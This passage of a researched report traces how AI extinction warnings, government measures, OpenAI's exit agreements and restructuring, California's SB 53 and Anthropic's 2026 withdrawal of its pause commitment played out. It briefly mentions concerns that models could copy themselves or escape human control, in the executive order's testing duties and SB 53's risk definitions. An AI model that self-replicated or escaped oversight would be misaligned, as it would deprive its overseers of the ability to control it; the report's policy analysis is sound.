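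The warnings gave the public little to ask of any particular company. The pause letter did demand an action, but Hinton said Google had acted responsibly, and the executives who signed the May statement warned about their own industry without saying what any of them should do differently. In Entman's terms, the statement defined a problem but named no culprit and offered hardly any remedy.

### What governments did

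The Senate hearing of 16 May took place two weeks before the extinction statement, though people often remember it as a response. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal opens by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He lists disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and deepfakes as harms, and calls the loss of millions of jobs his "biggest nightmare". Senator Josh Hawley asks whether AI will turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

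PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The law firm Pillsbury counted at least four senators, from both parties, who supported a federal AI agency. Three years later there was still no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treated compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

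President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The White House order told the commerce secretary to make companies report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models. They had to disclose:

- their training activities, and how they protected them from theft or sabotage
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned
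- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

Until officials wrote testing guidelines, the reports had to cover tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Of these abilities, self-copying is the most closely related to loss of control.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, so the smallest cluster on the government's list, running flat out, would have needed this long to reach the model threshold:

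10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days

These reporting duties were binding. They rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A company whose tests went badly had to tell the government the results and any steps it had taken in response, but this part of the order did not require it to hold the model back.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. He called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. His own order of June 2026 created a voluntary pre-release review for companies.

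Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate on research and "encouraged" developers to be open about their safety plans, but no government or company took on a binding duty.

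The summit did lead to some voluntary promises. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to test their models and to publish plans for handling severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The organisers of the 2025 summit in Paris then replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and the think tank CEPA pointed out that the Delhi declaration of February 2026 contained neither "risk" nor "safety". Brookings (2026) described an agenda that had moved from safety to the spread and adoption of AI.

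### How well the attention cycle fits

Google searches about existential risk from AI followed Downs's issue-attention cycle, rising steeply in the spring of 2023 and falling back later in the year. Unprompted mentions of AI as an extinction risk also rose in surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Asked to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, about 6.9 per cent of American respondents mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The second survey came after both ChatGPT's rise and the pause letter, so it can't separate their effects.

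Stated concern moved differently. The polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in early April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more results.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
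| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The fall to 36 per cent fits Downs's cycle, but the recovery in 2025 doesn't, unless a new event set off another cycle. The series starts five days after the pause letter's press launch, so it has no baseline and can't show whether the letter made people more worried. A similar question in early 2026 drew 41 per cent, but YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI, so the result can't be added to the table.

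AI did not rank high among people's worries. In April 2023, more Americans were concerned about at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI. Two years later, AI still ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

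They add that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These claims need some care, because a large spike in 2025 can make a real but smaller one in 2023 look flat on a search chart. Still, it's hard to find evidence that the warnings led the public to demand regulation.

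Government activity fits the cycle better. The executive order and the summit both came within about five months of the May statement, as Peters and Hogwood's findings would suggest. The cycle fits less well after that. Downs thought that programmes created during the surge tend to outlive it, but the executive order, the only measure with legal force, was repealed, and the summits survived by moving to other topics. A new president explains the repeal better than public boredom does.

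It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed to the official response. Hawley told the May hearing that it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". If so, AI products were much of the reason for the hearing, and senators might well have called Altman to testify without any open letter. There is a stronger case that the warnings influenced the content of what followed. A reporting duty that covers self-replication and a declaration that mentions catastrophic harm both reflect concerns that the letter and the statement had publicized, though officials could also have heard them privately from the same experts.

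### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today", and called the extinction narratives fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage. Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms made similar complaints. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislative attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted present problems to come first, which shows that the argument can also suit a company. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

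*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats this "Distraction Argument" as one of three main objections in the popular media to worrying about AI extinction. The argument is persuasive because legislatures and newsrooms have limited attention, so concern about extinction could crowd out concern about AI's present harms. Some critics add that the makers of today's AI products had a motive for signing the May statement, since regulators busy with a hypothetical superintelligence may leave those products alone.

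The people behind the warnings raised more immediate harms alongside extinction risk rather than presenting the two as a choice. In the pause letter, they asked about propaganda and automated jobs before they mentioned loss of control, and the first work they cited was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others who became some of the strongest critics of extinction talk. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address harms that people already feel. Still, a warning can crowd out other stories even if its author doesn't want it to.

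### A test on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

That makes 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

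Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real news, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison.

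Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three questions: whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely it was in the next ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi used only the first of these in the first experiment. They came to think it mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

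Extinction headlines did what their writers would hope. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. For present harms, the comparison with the group that read nothing looks like this:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
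| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards to compensate.

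Five of the six estimates point away from distraction, and the only clearly significant one is an increase. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People who had just read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less. The effect did not reappear in June, in a larger American sample where each person rated every harm instead of one. Based on the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the May and June estimates is a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be a very mild distraction effect.

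Participants also consistently rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes's description of the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* was more cautious than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risk was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

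The objection was persuasive because attention is scarce, but the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of that scarcity. A participant who rated one harm at nine out of ten could rate the next at nine as well, whereas an editor with one front-page slot or a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about petitions and policies, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings.

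Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of coverage. By 2024, even the people who read nothing in the experiment had lived through a year of extinction stories. If that coverage had already dulled their concern about bias or fraud, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar judgement, accepting the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

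### Searches, money and laws

Public records from 2023 show few signs that talk of extinction distracted institutions from other AI issues, though such distraction should have left traces there. Average search interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright was higher after extinction talk surged in the spring than between ChatGPT's launch and the surge, while interest in autonomous weapons fell.

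A general rise in interest in AI could hide a distraction effect, so one regression on search data from January 2022 holds that interest constant. It finds that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in searches about existential risk goes with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects are indistinguishable from zero. The regression is sound only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is a strong assumption in a year of lawsuits, strikes and product launches.

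Funding for critics of present harms grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $114,000 and $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of this money may have been under review before the pause letter, and no one can know what they would have given without the extinction debate.

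Lawmakers also kept working on other harms. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including privacy technology, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as its reporting duties, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

The Bletchley summit is the strongest evidence for the critics' charge of distraction. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already handling those harms. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting's agenda, but it implies that the meeting had limited room and that extinction-related risks got most of it.

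Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks groups working on long-run safety and groups working on present harms have helped each other in policy fights since 2023, despite being reluctant to cooperate. The evidence up to the end of 2023 weakly supports him on money and legislation, because it covers only a few months and lacks a comparison.

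More data might not end the dispute, because much of the disagreement about attention comes from disagreement about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible will regard any attention to it as wasted, even if it takes nothing from other causes, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would accept a good deal of distraction to reduce it.

### Which messages move people?

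In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether extinction warnings change people's minds about AI. It showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans and questioned them before and afterwards. Of those shown an article in *The Economist*, 52 per cent gave AI more prominence among possible causes of extinction, compared with 48 per cent for a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and around 30 per cent for two items from Fox News.

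Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points after the *Economist* and CNN items, and by 0.7 to 0.9 after the Fox items. People's estimates of the likelihood of extinction changed most, by 11 percentage points, after an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants AI development shut down. Another *Time* article in the test, co-written by the Observatory's own director, was among the least effective on that measure.

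The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 per cent of participants shown an item from the *Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with an average of fewer than 60 per cent for Fox. But the items also differed in length, format and argument, and with 50 people per item, the gap between 48 and 52 per cent is two people. The test had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after watching a video about AI killing everyone can guess what the researcher hopes to see. No one surveyed the participants again later to see whether the change had lasted. In the experiment by King and colleagues, the effect of news on public discussion disappeared within a week.

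On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about action instead of belief, asking which messages would make them more likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

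Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last among most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three barriers to explain why the extinction message performed poorly. One is mortality avoidance. Psychologists have found that reminders of death can make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs.

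Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. A quantity that doubles every four months is eight times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three years. Someone who watches the first doubling and expects the quantity to grow by the same amount every four months would predict only a tenfold rise in three years. That person will find a forecast of rapid AI progress absurd even if the arithmetic is right. The bias also affects highly educated people, including some who know about it.

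The remaining barrier is that extinction by AI has no link to most people's lives. People engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves. Nobody has lived through anything like a machine takeover, but many parents can imagine a chatbot harming their child.

All three explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test any of them. Respondents may have ranked extinction last simply because they think it's unlikely. Mortality avoidance is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own evidence, since the stories it credits with rousing the public in August 2025 were about the deaths of teenagers. People seem to care more about whether a story relates to their own lives than whether it is about death.

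The ranking is also only relative, so a respondent who would sign a petition after any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as one who would sign after none of them. No one in the survey actually had to sign anything. A strategy built on jobs faces a serious problem, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

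The authors work in advocacy. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them are based, tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, Blue State is a campaign agency and the Centre for Future Generations is a think tank. They have an interest in finding that better campaigns would work. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them and their colleagues to act, so it must have been uncomfortable to report that the same warnings don't move most people.

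Events since then support only part of their conclusion. Worry about jobs did grow. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

But in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of extinction, the theme that had come last in the test, drew a surge of public attention. This doesn't refute the survey, because paying attention is different from signing a petition, but it does count against dropping the subject. Jobs and children also weren't behind the White House's change of course that June, which *CIO Dive* attributed to the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Trippenbach and colleagues compared short written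 messages, not events such as a resignation or the demonstration of a capability.

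## OpenAI's exit agreements and restructuring, 2024 to 2025

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most paid work better than people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and kept control. Altman, the chief executive, presented the nonprofit's control as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in 2023, "The board can fire me."

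In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO. The board said he was "not consistently candid" with it and gave no details, even when employees protested. Altman arranged to move to Microsoft, and most of the staff threatened to follow him. He soon got his job back, and most of the directors resigned.

The directors would not say what Altman had been less than candid about, so reporters had little material for a story about oversight. The personal conflict was much easier to follow. Most readers probably saw a fight over who would run OpenAI, though it's hard to say how the coverage as a whole divided. But the events did raise a question about oversight, since the board had used its main power over the chief executive and failed. Six months later, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the board could fire Altman,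 "but it couldn't make the move stick". Her article was mainly about the contracts that kept former employees quiet.

### The exit agreements

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Within days Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the team responsible for keeping future superhuman AI under control. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". On Friday he explained in a widely read post that he thought the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture, but other former employees said almost nothing.

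Piper published the reason the same Friday. She had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many, this was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached, left without signing. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

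OpenAI gave way in stages over six days:

| Date | What Vox published | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | The terms of the agreement and the threat to equity | Stated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so |
| 18 May | | Altman apologised, said he had not known about the provision, and promised to change the paperwork |
| 22 May | Leaked documents, with deadlines and executives' signatures | Announced that it would drop the non-disparagement clause and release most former staff from it |
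| 23 May | | Wrote to former staff to confirm this |

Former employees had given Vox many of the documents behind the second story. One separation letter, signed by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "we're just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take away employees' equity in this way was "egregious and unusual".

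When another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and warned that he would be shut out of future share sales. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale, and equity they can't sell is worth little. The threat was consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

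OpenAI had cited the incorporation papers of its equity-holding company as the source of its authority. Piper found three signatures on their signature page, dated 10 April 2023, all of them Altman's. Much of the argument was then about whether Altman had told the truth when he said he didn't know about the clauses. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested he did know. A signature doesn't prove that someone read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer Vox's question about how the clauses got there without his knowledge. The focus on Altman made the story personal again, as in November 2023, but this time anyone could read the documents. AI companies often supply the material for stories about them, but here OpenAI had to respond to papers it had not chosen to release.

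OpenAI said that it had made a mistake and was already correcting it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the Vox story. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong agreements to 2017 or earlier. If Kwon was right, OpenAI might have made the correction without the Vox story. But it was still pressing people to sign within seven days that spring, and it conceded more after each article. When it announced the release, it apologised for "only changing this language now". Press coverage probably influenced the timing.

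It is less clear whether the reaction of employees or of the public mattered more. Sources told Vox that the first article caused an uproar inside the company, where equity often made up most of a person's expected pay. Six months earlier, the same workforce had helped overturn a board decision. Executives may have feared losing staff more than public disapproval. If so, the article worked by informing a few hundred employees rather than by drawing millions of readers' attention to AI risk.

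The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as reaching a majority of former employees. Vox also wanted a commitment that critics could take part in share sales. OpenAI replied only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

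### From a promise to a law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

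California partly closed this gap. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law also prohibits contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or legal violations to the authorities (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). A company that put such a ban in an exit agreement today would be breaking the law.

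The protection is narrower than it sounds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the main limits:

- Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people this includes.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.
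- Protected reports of catastrophic risk go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.
- Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000. The law's strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is less than 0.002 per cent of that. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more.

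It is not clear that SB 53 would have helped Kokotajlo if it had existed in May 2024. His doubts about OpenAI's future conduct would have been hard to present as a specific danger of 50 deaths. He also spoke to the public rather than to an official, and the law's list of protected recipients does not include journalists.

The bill originally covered contractors. The California Assembly analysis lists their removal among several late concessions, along with a cut from $10 million to $1 million in the maximum civil penalty for other violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the narrower protection to late amendments. This looks like quiet politics in Culpepper's sense, though business was not united, since Anthropic supported the bill.

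It is also uncertain how much the exit agreements influenced SB 53, which came sixteen months after the Vox articles. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cited testimony at hearings and a report commissioned by the governor. The connection is more direct in Washington, where Republican Senator Chuck Grassley's office has justified his AI Whistleblower Protection Act by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

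Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. He introduced it in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that it was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and a Democratic senator, Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, AI employees still had to rely on a mix of state laws and federal rules for particular kinds of wrongdoing. New York's general law is among the broadest, because it covers a serious danger to even one person.

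OpenAI tested this patchwork again in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It reportedly did so after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers. Their letter had no legal force, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to an outside research group.

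### The restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, the other safeguard that had looked weak in November 2023. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

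On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two days later, twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about the exit agreements. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Musk owned another competitor. OpenAI countersued Musk that week for "bad-faith tactics", which made it easy for the press to cover this part of the dispute as another quarrel between Musk and Altman.

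Former employees and independent experts also wrote an open letter that month, addressed to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. They asked the two officials to stop the plan. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, they named six safeguards at risk:

- the priority of the mission over profit
- the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, which attorneys general can enforce
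- the cap on investors' profits
- a board with a majority of independent members
- the nonprofit's right to govern AGI
- a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first

Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, this letter told particular officials to do a particular thing that was within their power.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control of the commercial arm, which would still become a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the two attorneys general. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions". Board chair Bret Taylor called the new plan "extremely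 close" to the existing structure. Altman also said it worked well enough for investors to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. If investors had refused, OpenAI might have fought harder for the original plan.

The two states finished their reviews in late October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by organisers of the open letter, compares the result with what came before:

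| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer project | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as a published principle |
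| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, with no further claim | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. It is still hard to tell whether the stake was a fair price for the unlimited claim on profits above the caps that the nonprofit gave up, because OpenAI has not published the caps in full.

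The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must publish a progress report every year, make senior executives available to the attorney general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before major changes of control. A court in San Francisco settles any disputes.

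These duties are binding and deal directly with the release of dangerous models. They guarantee that a committee can halt a release, but they don't specify any danger that would require it to. Apart from the committee's chair, the nonprofit and the company started with the same directors, who would in effect supervise themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that the nonprofit's right to extra shares depends on fast growth, which could make it reluctant to slow the company down. The group still judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan. Musk's lawyer dismissed it as a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Other critics said in CalMatters's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that it had too many holes.

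### Embarrassment and legal power

Public pressure probably worked differently in the two decisions. In May 2024, Vox had a document and a former employee who had put a large sum of money at risk, and the demand was one OpenAI could meet by email. If the company had never cancelled anyone's equity, as it said, then promising not to do so also cost it no cash.

Any victims of OpenAI's restructuring would be members of the public at some future date, and the remedy lay in the wording of corporate charters. But Bonta and Jennings had legal authority from the start and could go to court whether or not the restructuring was in the news. California law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that operate in the state.

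The dates also suggest that the open letter of April 2025 did not prompt the reviews, though earlier news about OpenAI may have prompted either one. Jennings began her review more than a year before she finished it on 28 October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so she started before OpenAI announced its plan in December 2024. Bonta said in a statement carried by TipRanks that his investigation had lasted a year and a half.

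The letter could still have strengthened the officials' position. It gave them arguments from former employees and warned them, as elected politicians, that a weak settlement would draw criticism. The October terms restored some of what the letter requested, including the mission's priority in safety decisions and a majority of independent directors, but not the profit caps or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. This partial match is weak evidence of influence, because lawyers defending a charity would probably have raised many of the same points without the letter. Its effect is also hard to isolate because the negotiations were private, OpenAI was under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from investors at the same time, and no comparable company went through the same process without an open letter.

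Attention had also shifted elsewhere by the time OpenAI agreed to binding terms. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that followed gave the completed restructuring one line under "other news" and a new petition against superintelligence a full article. The binding terms are harder to undo than the promise OpenAI made in the week of the Vox stories. OpenAI could put a non-disparagement clause back into its standard paperwork on its own, within the limits of SB 53, but it can't end the California memorandum unless the attorney general agrees in writing.

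## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing AI models that it could not make safe. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about the dangers of AI had founded the company. It made the promise in September 2023, and the promise was a large part of its claim to be more careful than its rivals. Reporters covered the withdrawal the same day. But Anthropic was also in a public fight with the Pentagon that week, and on 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The evidence that these bigger stories crowded out coverage of the withdrawal is weaker than the timing suggests.

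### What the company had promised

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have safeguards such as filters on dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

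If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also monitor any new model in training. If that model matched the one it could not yet protect, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of safeguards the company had defined.

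A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the existing safeguards but turned most of the stronger future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some promises to delay survived in an appendix, though only for models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

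| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause until safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close and have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| Rivals are close and lack strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No promise to delay |

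The bottom row matters most because Anthropic thought this situation was likely enough to prepare for. Instead of a pause, the company promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model of that very advanced kind and the public version leaves out important information.

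### The argument over a lone pause

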